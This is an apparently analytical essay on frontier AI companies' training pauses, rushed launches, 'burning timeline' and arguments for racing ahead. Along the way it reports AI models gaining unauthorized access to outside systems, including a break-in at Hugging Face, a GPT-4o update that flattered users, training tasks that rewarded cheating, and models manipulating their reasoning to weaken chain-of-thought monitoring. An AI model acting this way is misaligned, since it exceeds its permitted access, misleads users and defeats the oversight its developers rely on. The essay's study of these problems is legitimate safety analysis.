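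OpenAI gave up more here than a few weeks of training. It had already paid to build the model, and releasing it would have given the company a better product to sell until GPT-6.2 Astra came out in mid-November. Still, customers don't want an assistant that misreports its own work, so the lost sales may have been modest. The timing was also convenient for OpenAI. Beaumont (2026) noted in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* that the announcement came a day before AI executives were due to meet President Trump, when their companies were under pressure over how people could abuse their models.

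### How Anthropic, Meta and Google responded

Four days before OpenAI's August announcement, Anthropic argued that it would not have to pause its most capable models as long as it followed the safeguards in its risk report. Then, on August 31, it disclosed that it had paused its riskier reinforcement learning for several weeks after its models gained unauthorized access to outside computer systems. It had restarted most of that training by the time it published *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

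The two companies probably paused at around the same time, but there is little evidence that either paused because the other had. Each was dealing with its own security failures. *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) reports that some people in the industry credited the employees' letter *Pacing the Frontier*. An undisclosed pause can still reduce the danger from a company's own models, but it can't persuade a rival that it is safe to slow down too. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Nolan that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing", not ad hoc decisions.

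Meta was arguing for nearly the opposite. In a 6,500-word essay, Mark Zuckerberg called for superintelligent AI to reach as many individuals as possible instead of staying with a few companies or governments. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas* (2026) contrasted the essay with OpenAI's August 18 announcement, but the essay wasn't a reply, since Axios (2026) had covered it eight days earlier. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reported that Meta, Google and Anthropic all announced updates to their leading models in the week OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra.

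OpenAI did not obviously lose ground by pausing. A table in *Claude Mythos 5.2*, an Anthropic product page from November, allows a rough comparison between GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, which Anthropic released at about the same time. GPT-6 Astra did better on seven of ten tests unrelated to security. Anthropic's next model, Fable 5.2, beat GPT-6 Astra on all ten. OpenAI then released GPT-6.2 Astra, which the independent tester Artificial Analysis ranked second overall in November, behind Fable 5.2.

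OpenAI was therefore close behind the leader three months after the pause. It might have been ahead without the pause, but Anthropic's models already topped most independent rankings in July, and a two-week delay is too short to separate its effect from everything else that affects a model's quality.

### Anthropic's limits on Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 and said it did not plan to make the model generally available, because it was unusually good at finding and exploiting security flaws. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* noted that this was the first time Anthropic had published a model card, a document describing a model's abilities and risks, without putting the model on the market.

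Only organizations on an approved list could use Claude Mythos Preview. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock now offers Claude Mythos Preview (Gated Research Preview)* (2026) explained that the aim was to let the companies and volunteers who maintain critical software fix flaws before attackers found them. The programmer Simon Willison noted that the program included $100 million in usage credits and $4 million in donations to open-source security groups. According to Build Fast with AI, Anthropic charged participants $25 per million tokens (fragments of words) they put into the model and $125 per million it produced. That was five times the price of Claude Opus 4.7.

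We have no reliable figure for the sales Anthropic gave up. Ordinary customers might have bought a great deal at those prices, or very little. The restriction did not deter investors, since the company reached a $965 billion valuation in May, ahead of OpenAI. Business customers also kept paying premium prices despite complaints about cost and restrictions, according to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026). Announcing that a model is too dangerous to sell also advertises the company's skill at building models.

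Anthropic then began selling most of what it had withheld, with lasting restrictions on only a narrow set of abilities. By the end of August it offered Claude Fable 5, from a line of models with Mythos-level abilities and added safeguards that block or limit risky work in areas such as cybersecurity and biology. The November versions, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, share the same underlying model. Vetted security teams and life scientists can apply for the Mythos version, which is priced at $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, about a third of the Preview's price.

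That may explain why rivals were willing to copy it. OpenAI similarly released GPT-6 Astra broadly to ordinary users but let only a short list of testers use it for advanced hacking. US export controls also made Mythos 5 unavailable at one point, but the government made that decision, so it isn't evidence of Anthropic's willingness to lose sales.

### The delays that ended with ChatGPT

The longest delays happened before 2025. Google announced a chatbot called Meena in January 2020 but did not release it to the public, partly because managers worried about the safety and fairness of its answers. Two of Meena's leading developers left Google in 2021 to found the chatbot company Character.AI. Anthropic trained the first version of Claude in spring 2022 and used it for safety research instead of releasing it.

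OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022, and by the end of March 2023 Google and Anthropic had released their own chatbots. Anthropic said it began offering Claude because the gap between its model and the public state of the art had narrowed. This was a reasonable argument, since withholding Claude would no longer have kept much new capability from the public.

Premise 3 fits these two cases well. Both companies gave up a head start, a rival took the market, and people got the technology anyway. But Google's caution was also commercial, because a chatbot that answers questions directly could have hurt its search advertising. Neither company thought a 2022 chatbot could cause a catastrophe, so they had less reason to hold out than a developer might have now.

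These cases are the closest Google has come to OpenAI's 2026 pause or Anthropic's limits on Mythos. Since then, Google DeepMind's best-known safety decisions have mostly been about how quickly it released and documented its models.

### Launches that came before the safety work was finished

Bard, Google's response to ChatGPT, is one of the better documented rushed launches from before 2025. Bloomberg reported in April 2023 that an employee who tested the chatbot had called it "a pathological liar", and that the head of Google's AI governance group had overruled her team's assessment that it was not ready. Google released Bard as an experiment.

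The best documented case is OpenAI's launch of GPT-4o in May 2024. The company had recently adopted a procedure for testing whether its models could help cause catastrophes, and its safety team had to complete the tests in about a week to meet the launch date. Employees told the Washington Post that managers had planned the launch party before anyone knew whether the model was safe to release. "We basically failed at the process," one said. OpenAI said it had not cut corners but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its staff. The parents of a teenager who killed himself after long conversations with ChatGPT later alleged in a lawsuit that OpenAI moved the launch up to beat a Google announcement by a day. OpenAI denies responsibility for his death.

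Testing periods became shorter still in 2025. In April, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving some testers only days to evaluate new models, compared with months for earlier ones. One person who had tested GPT-4 said that some of its dangerous abilities were discovered only two months into testing. OpenAI said that automated tests had made it more efficient. That is a fair reason to spend less time on tests a computer can run, but not on looking for problems that experts find only by using a model for a long time.

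Also in April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that flattered users excessively, and withdrew it within days. Some expert testers had warned that the model's behavior felt slightly off. OpenAI later admitted that it had launched the update anyway because users who tried it liked it, and called this the wrong decision. In March, Google had released Gemini 2.5 Pro about three weeks before publishing a safety report on it.

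Anthropic has said that by the spring of 2026 it was producing training environments faster than it could check them. These are simulated tasks, scored automatically, in which a model practices. In April the company froze all changes to them for about a month and found faults in more than 10%, including tasks that rewarded cheating. Staff had sometimes dismissed real warnings as false alarms. Anthropic suspects that the remaining flaws contributed to its security incidents that summer.

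The freeze lasted longer than OpenAI's two-week pause, but it stopped changes to the environments, and training may have continued. Also in April, Anthropic began a separate effort to strengthen security across the company. It moved about 150 product engineers from work that earns money to security, reliability and privacy, and its product teams paused most new features.

Nobody can count how often companies choose caution over speed. Companies announce their own pauses, but most rushed launches become public only if staff complain to a reporter or leave. Hurried tests that nobody leaked and delays that companies never mentioned are missing from the record.

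### Cars and aircraft

Deadlines and competition have weakened safety in older industries too. Ford developed the Pinto in about two years, instead of the usual three or more, and from 1970 sold it with a fuel tank that could rupture in a rear-end collision. Boeing hurried the 737 MAX to market after Airbus began selling a more fuel-efficient jet, and played down new flight-control software partly to spare airlines the cost of retraining pilots in simulators. Two MAX crashes in 2018 and 2019 killed 346 people. Like the AI developers, these companies accepted dangers that their customers could not see. But Ford eventually recalled 1.5 million cars, and American regulators grounded the MAX for 20 months, which helped to cost Boeing more than $20 billion. Airbus had no reason to copy Boeing's mistake, because airlines could buy its planes instead. An AI catastrophe could hurt people who never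 chose to use any company's product, and might leave nobody able to order a recall. Boeing's case also suggests that regulation may not solve the problem by itself, since the regulator had let Boeing's own employees do much of the safety certification.

### From weeks to years

In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each gave up several weeks of some training and stayed at the front of the industry. This refutes the strongest version of the argument against voluntary restraint, which holds that investors and rivals prevent any costly safety measure. Companies can restrain themselves on this scale, at least after a public embarrassment, when staff and customers also want it.

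But investors had little chance to object, because both companies were still private in August. Heath (2026), in *Will Anthropic slow down?*, called OpenAI's monitoring "a substantial compute tax" and thought the stock market would have reacted strongly if OpenAI had been listed. Managers also chose these measures themselves, so no trust or safety committee had to overrule them.

In Gan's model, a developer that nearly stopped while its rivals continued would finish about four years after them, a delay roughly a hundred times as long as OpenAI's two-week pause. During those years, customers would switch and researchers would leave, while the company would still have to pay for computing power. No frontier developer has tried a delay close to that long. The nearest examples are Google and Anthropic, which held back chatbots but gave up within four months of ChatGPT's launch, when they had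 far less to lose than they do now.

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote in September that no developer had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to "continue responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer". He hoped that voluntary slowdowns would become common until the industry had shared safety standards. If the problems take months of work instead of weeks, the companies will have to decide whether to keep waiting while a competitor sells a better model.

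## What "burning timeline" means

Critics say a company "burns timeline" when it does something that brings closer the date when AI is forecast to become dangerous. OpenAI and Anthropic each paused some of their training for a few weeks in 2026, but critics charge that such companies had already brought AGI forward by much longer than that. If so, the pauses made up for only a little of the lost time.

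### An oil company that promises to change later

The phrase "burning timeline" appears in the blogger Scott Alexander's 2023 essay *OpenAI's "Planning For AGI And Beyond"*, a response to the OpenAI statement of that name. Alexander attributed the argument to "doomers", people who expect AI to end in disaster, so the phrase may well be older than his essay. The worry behind it is certainly older, since he recalled that alignment researchers in the early 2010s wanted above all to avoid a race.

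Alexander asked his readers to imagine an excellent statement on climate change from ExxonMobil. The company has talked to the top environmentalists and promises to do everything they recommend once climate change becomes a real threat. Until then it will keep selling oil. An environmentalist might be grateful, but would also wonder how the company planned to recognize that moment, and whether it had already passed.

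Alexander raised an objection to his own oil example. Every bit of warming does some harm, whereas AI may do very little until it reaches a certain level of capability. GPT-3 hadn't hurt anyone, so perhaps OpenAI could sell chatbots now and worry later. The critics answer that work on a harmless chatbot still speeds up the arrival of a dangerous system. Alexander changed his example to match. In the new version, environmentalists are on course to have solar power ready in 2045, and then ExxonMobil invents a new kind of oil that will put every major city underwater by 2031.

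Alexander took his dates for AI from Metaculus, a forecasting website. In 2022 its users expected superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, in about 2043. By early 2023 they expected it in 2031. Alignment researchers now seemed to have eight years to learn to control such a system instead of twenty, though Alexander thought the forecast had moved too far.

A forecast can also change a lot without the real date changing. Suppose forecasters in 2022 think superintelligence is equally likely to arrive in 2031 or 2055, for an average of 2043. Then a new chatbot impresses them so much that they rule out 2055. Their forecast moves twelve years earlier, but if superintelligence was going to arrive in 2031 anyway, they have only learned how little time they had, and the chatbot hasn't burned any of it.

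### The date with the act and the date without it

The timeline that an act burns is the difference between two dates:

*Timeline burned = expected date of dangerous AI without the act − expected date with it.*

If a launch moves the expected date from June 2031 to January 2031, it burns five months. If a pause moves the date from January to March, it burns minus two months, because the pause added time.

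Anyone using the definition first has to decide which AI counts as dangerous. A discovery might bring AI that can replace human researchers a year closer but superintelligence only two months closer, if a shortage of chips would slow the later steps anyway. The average arrival date also cannot be calculated if there is some chance that nobody ever builds dangerous AI. It is then better to compare the median dates, when the chance that it has arrived reaches 50%.

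It is hard to estimate when AGI would have arrived without the act, because nobody can observe that date. Suppose company A discovers a better training method in January, and its rival B would have discovered it in July. Work that depends on the method can start six months sooner, so A burns at most about six months. It burns less if something other than the method was limiting progress. It could burn a little more if A's announcement attracts investors whom B's would not have. If B was equally likely to need another six months or another two years, the expected limit is 15 months.

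This method of counting understates how much timeline companies in a close race burn together, so a small figure for one company is a poor defense of the industry. Suppose A makes a discovery in January, B would have made it in February and C in March, but nobody else would have made it for three years. A burns one month, and B and C burn nothing because A got there first. Together they burned three years, since the discovery would have come that much later if all three had held back, but each can truthfully claim that it changed the date by a month at most.

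### Racing, quick releases and spending a lead

Racing means speeding up because of rivals, which doesn't always burn timeline. Two companies can race to sell a cheaper transcription service without bringing AGI closer. Burning timeline doesn't require rivals either, since a company can do it just by being good at research.

A company can release a model quickly without burning timeline. When OpenAI did its tests of GPT-4o for catastrophic risks in about a week, it may have made the launch riskier without making AGI arrive sooner. A company that trains increasingly powerful models and uses them only for its own research could burn a lot of timeline without releasing anything.

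Spending a lead has nearly the opposite effect, although Alexander uses the word "burn" for both. A developer spends its lead when it uses its time ahead of the nearest rival for safety work instead of further progress. Suppose the leader would build a dangerous system in 2030 and its rival would build one in 2032. If the leader stops for two years, dangerous AI arrives in 2032 instead of 2030, so by the definition above the leader has burned minus two years. It may have burned some timeline earlier to get that lead, and whether the exchange is worthwhile is a separate question.

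### Chatbots, secrets and safety research

A harmless chatbot burns timeline if its success persuades investors to fund much larger models, even if the company didn't intend this. The definition counts only investment that would not have happened anyway. If another company's chatbot would have attracted the same investors a year later, the first company is responsible only for bringing their investment forward by a year.

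While a discovery stays secret, it can't help rivals, so it burns timeline only by speeding up the company that made it. It burns none if that company is in third place and stays there, but if the company is in the lead, each month of work the discovery saves may bring AGI a month closer. Secrets also get out, because staff change jobs and spies steal files.

Anthropic has kept research secret on these grounds. In autumn 2026, the evaluator METR studied how much AI was speeding up the company's research. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, and described the redactions as aimed at information that "could accelerate other AI developers". The redactions also protect Anthropic's lead, so a company that didn't care about timelines would have wanted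 most of them too. METR could still share its main conclusions about risk, but outsiders could not check most of the evidence behind them.

Alignment research can burn timeline when it makes models more useful. Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind developed reinforcement learning from human feedback largely as a safety technique. People compare a model's answers, and training pushes the model toward the kind they prefer. OpenAI later used the technique to turn a program that continued text into ChatGPT, which people could talk to.

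The researchers may still have been right to work on it. Suppose a technique burns three months of the five years that remain, but makes the rest of the safety work 10% more productive. In the 57 months left, the researchers can do nearly 63 months' worth of work at the old rate, which is more than the 60 they would have done without the technique. It has still burned three months, because the definition covers only the time lost, not whether the technique was worth developing.

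The most awkward case is a new company that enters the field because it worries about safety. Alexander describes OpenAI as one. He thought DeepMind might have gone slowly and got everything right if nobody had challenged it, and he blamed OpenAI's founding in 2015 for wrecking that plan. Anthropic's founders then left OpenAI and started a third competitor. The forum post *Claude 3.5 Sonnet* recounts that Dario Amodei gave the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz the impression that Anthropic would not "meaningfully advance the frontier with a launch". Anthropic never made this a firm public promise, and by November 2026 its Fable 5.2 led the field.

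A fair estimate has to subtract what the founders would otherwise have done. If they had stayed at OpenAI, they would probably have helped it build better models sooner. Anthropic's own contribution is the additional speedup from its extra capital and its pressure on OpenAI. Some of its staff think the pressure is now severe. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reported that one researcher, Jacob Coxon, left in September because he did not want to contribute to a race between the two companies. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly supported him and wrote that the company did "not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence".

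### What happened after ChatGPT

Critics most often have ChatGPT in mind, and OpenAI's rivals reacted to it quickly. Google's management declared a "code red" within weeks of its release, according to the New York Times. By April 2023, Google and Anthropic had both released chatbots, and that month Google merged its two main AI laboratories.

Rivals' fast reaction to ChatGPT is ambiguous evidence of how much timeline OpenAI burned. It burned a good deal if rivals copied it and so learned what to build, but little if they had already nearly finished similar systems. Google's Meena and the first Claude both predate ChatGPT, so ChatGPT cannot have led to either model. It probably did bring forward their successors, because Google and Anthropic now had a proven market to compete for.

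Alexander's own evidence has the same problem. He observed that several companies had comparable language models within months of OpenAI's, and concluded that its research had only "moved everyone forward together". But the closer those companies already were to building such models, the less timeline OpenAI can have burned by arriving first. His charge is strongest if they caught up quickly because they followed OpenAI's example. Release dates don't show why they caught up, but internal documents might, particularly research plans and budgets from just before and after the launch.

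Investment rose sharply too. Nvidia, the main supplier of AI chips, sold about $15 billion of data center products in the financial year that ended in January 2023 and $47.5 billion in the next. The timing fits, and ChatGPT surely accounts for some of the increase. To convert that increase into months of lost time, someone would have to estimate how much of the money would have arrived later without ChatGPT and how much sooner the extra chips will produce a dangerous system. Small changes in either estimate could change the result from a few months to a few years.

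### Forecasts in late 2026

The AI Futures Project's successive forecasts show how much such dates can change. In April 2025 its head, Daniel Kokotajlo, gave 2028 as his median for an "intelligence explosion", meaning very fast progress driven by AI that does AI research, according to Alexander's *Introducing AI 2027* (2025). By the end of that year, his median for a more modest step, AI that a company would rather keep than all its human software engineers, was late 2029. His forecast had moved later, although no company had done anything to lengthen the timeline. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) then moved the date for that step earlier, to mid-2028, partly because AI agents had become better at programming faster than expected. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) gave only slightly earlier dates.

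Less than three months later, the group's forecasts changed sharply. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all forecast that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027. This means AI so good that a company would rather have it and no human researchers than a team of the world's best researchers without AI. They also gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to do all white-collar work would arrive before 2028.

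Their biggest reason was METR's study of Anthropic. METR estimated that the company was making progress at about twice its historical rate, though it would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times. It guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues converted these estimates into a 1.7-fold speed-up due to AI. In August, even their most aggressive model had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November.

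Other forecasters have also shortened their timelines. *Quickly, There’s No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Paul Christiano thinks AI could take over within 6 to 12 months, and that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030. Many people disagree. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares forecasts with records of how AI performs on real work inside OpenAI and Google, measuring the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes 80% of the time. Task lengths extrapolated from benchmarks were 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's.

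If the short forecasts are right, each month matters much more than it used to. Six months was 2.5% of the twenty years that researchers seemed to have in 2022, but it would be half of a single remaining year. The forecasts combine the effects of every developer, the chip supply, AI's own contribution to research and the forecasters' changes of mind, so we can't tell from them who is responsible for the lost time. The November forecast also assumes no substantial deliberate slowdown, so it gives only one of the two dates in the definition.

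### The fall in pretraining loss

In November 2026 OpenAI published data on only its own models, which looks like a better way to isolate one company's effect. In pretraining, the first stage of building a language model, the model learns to predict the next fragment of text. Its loss measures how badly it predicts, so lower is better. OpenAI reported the loss of 13 models, going back to GPT-3.5, on code from its own systems that it had kept out of their training.

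Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to pretraining loss data in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for METR. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that, which is about seven times faster. METR has since widened the estimate to between four and ten times faster, depending on how one fits the trend, according to Techkoll's Swedish news report *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026).

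OpenAI's loss figures don't establish that it burns six years of timeline every year, because loss leaves out the reinforcement learning that follows pretraining, as Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan (2026), points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) notes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar losses, although OpenAI built them almost three years apart and GPT-5.2 was far more capable. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov found that, among models anyone can download, capability at a given loss still rose about half as fast as it did at the frontier. Techkoll adds that two broader indexes of capability show no break matching the one in OpenAI's loss.

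The break may also have a mundane cause. The LessWrong user gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied all the research it had saved up. If so, much of the sudden improvement in 2026 was OpenAI catching up to where it would have been without the failure. Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, though less clearly, so the two changes may have a common cause, such as better chips or AI that helps with research.

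Capability scores offer another clue, because the companies sped up at different times. The best score on an index that combines many benchmarks has grown almost twice as fast since April 2024 as in the two years before, according to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*. *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a blogger's thread that began in 2024, attributes that acceleration to OpenAI, which trained reasoning models to work through a problem before answering. Anthropic's scores began a similar acceleration only in late 2025.

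The gap of about a year between OpenAI's reasoning models and Anthropic's doesn't necessarily limit how much timeline OpenAI burned, because Anthropic's researchers spent that year watching OpenAI's approach succeed. Without that example, they might have taken longer, or Google might have made the advance before either company.

Forecasters could estimate the missing date more directly by publishing two forecasts before a company makes a big decision. For example, the first could assume that OpenAI starts its next large training run on schedule, and the second that it waits six months. The difference between the forecasts would be an estimate of how much timeline OpenAI burns by starting on schedule. The company would take only one of the two options, so the forecast for the other could be badly wrong without anyone finding out.

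## The case for moving fast now and slowing down later

A developer can admit that it is bringing AGI closer and still defend doing so by arguing that time gained just before AI becomes dangerous matters more than time lost now. OpenAI made part of this case in its 2023 statement *Planning for AGI and Beyond*. In *OpenAI's "Planning For AGI And Beyond"*, Alexander added the rest from debates he had heard, though he was skeptical of the case and unsure that OpenAI reasoned this way. The case has four arguments.

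### Learning from weaker systems

If the first very powerful AI arrived without warning, people might have only one chance to handle it correctly. OpenAI therefore wants to "continuously learn and adapt by deploying less powerful versions of the technology". Each release lets users, regulators and researchers find problems while the stakes are fairly low, and apply what they learn to the next one.

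Releases have sometimes worked this way, as when OpenAI withdrew an overly flattering GPT-4o update. A similar flaw in a far more capable model might have been much harder to correct.

Alexander objected that this is a reason to take small steps but not to take them quickly. A company that believed the argument would release a model, wait until society had adapted and researchers had learned all they could, and only then release the next. OpenAI instead launched ChatGPT in November 2022, helped Microsoft launch its Bing chatbot in February 2023 and was about to announce GPT-4. Suppose AGI is ten equal steps away. A company that takes one step a month avoids sudden jumps just as well as one that takes a step a year, but it gives regulators only a month to respond to each step and leaves little time to learn from it.

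Sam Altman has since moved toward Alexander's position. After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, he said that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development" so that society could harden itself against new capabilities, Axios reported. Samuel Hammond, whom Mowshowitz quotes, thinks capabilities have already begun to advance faster than society can adapt. He notes, for example, that METR could not measure how well models work on their own beyond about 13 hours.

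### Building a lead and spending it

The second argument assumes that safety research is more useful when researchers can study stronger models. As Alexander put it, someone who worked on the safety of industrial robot arms in the 1970s would have learned nothing useful about today's AI. If the careful developers are two years ahead of everyone else, they can stop for two years, now or later, before their rivals catch up. Stopping now would give researchers two more years to study chatbots that say offensive things, while waiting until just before AI becomes dangerous would give them two years with systems that might be able to invent weapons. The careful developers should therefore keep going at full speed and save their lead until then.

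Alexander noted that people who make this argument usually consider themselves careful. The argument also depends on a lasting lead, and few leads have lasted. GPT-4 topped Epoch AI's index of general capability for roughly a year after its release in March 2023. The second-longest lead, by OpenAI's o1, lasted a little over three months. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reported that first place had changed hands 17 times since February 2024, and that the median model held it for about seven weeks.

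These figures may understate how long companies lead, because a company can replace its own model at the top and may have a better one it hasn't released. But the gaps between released models are also small. In March 2026, Anthropic, xAI, Google and OpenAI were within 25 points of one another on a leaderboard where people vote for the better of two answers, according to Stanford HAI (2026). The points work like chess ratings, so voters would prefer the top company's answer to the fourth's only about 53% of the time.

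American companies as a group have a longer lead. Epoch AI found that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months. But no single American company can use that lead to slow down. If OpenAI stopped for seven months, Anthropic and Google would pass it long before any Chinese company did.

A leader that stops may also get less time than the gap suggests. Its rivals can see which approaches worked and may steal the details. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, note the view that espionage would make any country's advantage short-lived. AI could also help rivals close the gap faster. A rival that needs a year to catch up at today's pace would need only six months if AI doubled the speed of its research.

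Even a developer that keeps its lead might not use it for safety. Anthropic has made a written promise about this (discussed in *Promises that depend on what rivals do*). Rendall and colleagues worry that if a developer appeared to have aligned AGI, companies and governments would become complacent, much as decades without nuclear war have made people trust deterrence. A company that plans to switch to safety work also needs people who can do it. In August 2026, Yo Shavit of the OpenAI Foundation estimated that only about 20 of OpenAI's more than 1,000 researchers worked on keeping self-improving AI aligned and under control. He thought the company could not hire fast enough to fix this and would have to move people from other projects, according to Mowshowitz.

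### Using up an overhang before it becomes dangerous

An overhang is unused computing power or know-how that would let AI capability jump suddenly once someone used it. Alexander illustrated the danger of such a jump with two future AIs, one with an IQ of 200 and one with an IQ of 1,000. People could probably cope with the first and learn a lot from it, and it might help with alignment research, so people should want a long gap between the two.

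If researchers have already found most of the easy improvements by then, further progress will require larger computers, which take time and billions of dollars to build and which other people will notice. If many easy improvements remain undiscovered, the first AI might find them and turn itself into the second without any new hardware. On this view, research done now makes the most dangerous period longer. Altman argued similarly in 2023 that it was probably safest for AGI to arrive soon and for progress beyond it to be slow, partly because there would be less unused computing power.

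A pause in training would create an overhang if the supply of chips kept growing. Suppose today's largest training run uses one unit of computing power, dangerous AI needs 16, and the supply of chips doubles every year. Without a pause, dangerous AI arrives in four years. If developers stop training for two years but keep buying chips, the next run can use four units immediately. Dangerous AI still arrives in year four, and the pause has only replaced two doublings with one fourfold jump. If the pause also freezes the supply of chips, dangerous AI arrives in year six and there is no jump.

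The argument therefore works against a pause on training alone, but is much weaker against one that also covers chips. It also assumes that the supply of chips is independent of AI progress, but impressive models are a major reason to buy more chips. Fast progress uses up existing chips, but it also helps fund a larger supply later. Capital spending by the largest data center companies has quadrupled since GPT-4's release, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026).

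Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, called the overhang argument fragile in *"Endgame safety" for AGI* (2023) because it requires guessing which shortages will slow AI down, and in what order. He thought computing power was already so plentiful that AI could improve very quickly once anyone knew how to build AGI. If so, hurrying can no longer prevent that overhang.

An overhang can also build up at a company that is moving as fast as it can. If OpenAI's pretraining improved suddenly in 2026 because the company applied a backlog of research, racing did not prevent that jump.

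### Scares that come early enough

The fourth argument is that a frightening but limited accident would make people act. When Bing's chatbot threatened users in 2023, most people laughed. Alexander imagined that a stronger AI might one day kill a few people with a drone, and that governments would then respond, more talented people would work on alignment, and rival laboratories might agree to a truce. It would be much better for such an accident to happen five years before superintelligence than five months.

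But speed alone doesn't lengthen the warning. Suppose the scare is four years away and superintelligence is nine years away, which leaves five years to respond. If everyone works twice as fast, the scare comes in two years and superintelligence in four and a half, which leaves two and a half years. Moving fast lengthens the warning only if it slows later progress, so this argument depends on the overhang argument being right.

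The break-in at Hugging Face was the sort of scare Alexander described, except that nobody died. Some people did act. OpenAI and Anthropic paused some training. *Pacing the Frontier* asked the US government to help build tools for slowing AI down if that became necessary (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). Senator Bernie Sanders wrote to the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, quoted each company's promise to stop under certain conditions, and told them to stop now.

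The government did not order anyone to slow down. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in September that "we can't pause" because China would not, Axios reported. The White House accord later that month did not limit speed either. Alex Bores, a New York legislator, accused technology companies of asking for safety in public while paying lobbyists to fight it, and cited OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat state proposals for mandatory audits.

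The July scare therefore drew a more serious response than Bing, which people laughed at, but it came nowhere near producing a truce. It may also have come late. Lifland and colleagues now forecast that AI able to outperform the best human researchers will arrive in 2027. If they are right, the July incident gave six to 17 months' warning. On slower forecasts, governments still have years to respond.

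### When the trade is worthwhile

All four arguments ask people to give up a lot of time now for a little more time later. Alexander set three conditions for this to be a good deal:

1. Burning timeline now really does buy time later, for example because a developer gains a lead and keeps it.
2. A little time later is worth a lot of time now.
3. Everyone does their part when the time comes.

He doubted all three. OpenAI had caught up with DeepMind, and others had caught up with OpenAI. Most of the alignment researchers he had spoken to were already fully occupied with existing models. The third condition requires companies to start behaving responsibly just when their lead could earn them the most money, and governments to respond sensibly to a crisis.

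Suppose the slow path gives researchers ten years of ordinary safety work before AI becomes dangerous. The fast path gives them seven, but it also gives the careful developer a one-year lead. If the developer keeps that lead and uses it for safety work, the year is worth five ordinary ones because researchers can study much stronger systems. The fast path then provides the equivalent of twelve years of safety work, but only seven if the developer loses the lead or uses it to build products.

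Let *p* be the chance that the developer keeps the lead and spends it on safety. The fast path then gives 7 + 5*p* years' worth of safety work on average, which is more than ten only if *p* is above 60%. In general:

*Chance needed = ordinary years lost ÷ value of the lead in ordinary years.*

| Version of the example | Ordinary years lost | Value of the lead | Chance needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 3 | 5 | 60% |
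| A year of lead is worth ten ordinary years | 3 | 10 | 30% |
| A year of lead is worth three ordinary years | 3 | 3 | 100% |
| The fast path costs only one year | 1 | 5 | 20% |
| The lead lasts three months | 3 | 1.25 | Even certainty is not enough |

The 60% chance is harder to reach than it may seem, because the developer has to gain the lead, keep it until the right moment and then use it for safety. If each step has an 80% chance once the previous one has succeeded, the chance of all three is only 51%. To reach 60%, each step would need to be about 84% likely.

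The length of the lead matters just as much. With a seven-week lead, the median stay at the top of Epoch AI's index, each year of lead would have to be worth more than 22 ordinary years, even if the developer were certain to use it well. With a seven-month lead, the average gap between American and Chinese models, each year would have to be worth just over five.

The fast path can still be right if ordinary work would never be enough. Suppose making AI safe takes 11 years of work. The slow path gives only 10, so it always fails. The fast path gives 12 if the lead works out, so it is better even if that is unlikely. But if the job takes 9 years of work, the slow path always succeeds and the fast path only adds risk. So people who disagree about speed may actually disagree about whether anyone can solve alignment without experimenting on nearly dangerous systems.

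### How much stronger models help safety research

Strong models can help safety researchers by giving them something realistic to study and by doing some of the work. Pachocki (2026) wrote in *An Alien Mind* that progress on alignment had generally been "very intertwined with general AI progress". One of his examples is chain-of-thought monitoring, in which people or other models read the reasoning a model writes before it acts. This monitoring became possible because companies had built reasoning models.

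The same example also counts against waiting for stronger models. Pachocki reported that OpenAI can rely less and less on this kind of monitoring, because newer models can do more without writing out their reasoning and are better at manipulating what they do write. A researcher in the last year before dangerous AI might therefore have worse tools for studying models, even if the models themselves are more interesting.

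*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) provides the best evidence that AI can do alignment work. It covers ten problems, including deception, flattery and obedience to disguised harmful requests. For each problem, five agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 read the research literature, proposed ways to train a small open model and tested them. Each test allowed about half an hour of training on one chip. The agents shared their results and worked for up to 48 hours. Their best methods reduced all ten problems, including on tests the agents had never seen, and also worked on models up to 4.7 times as large.

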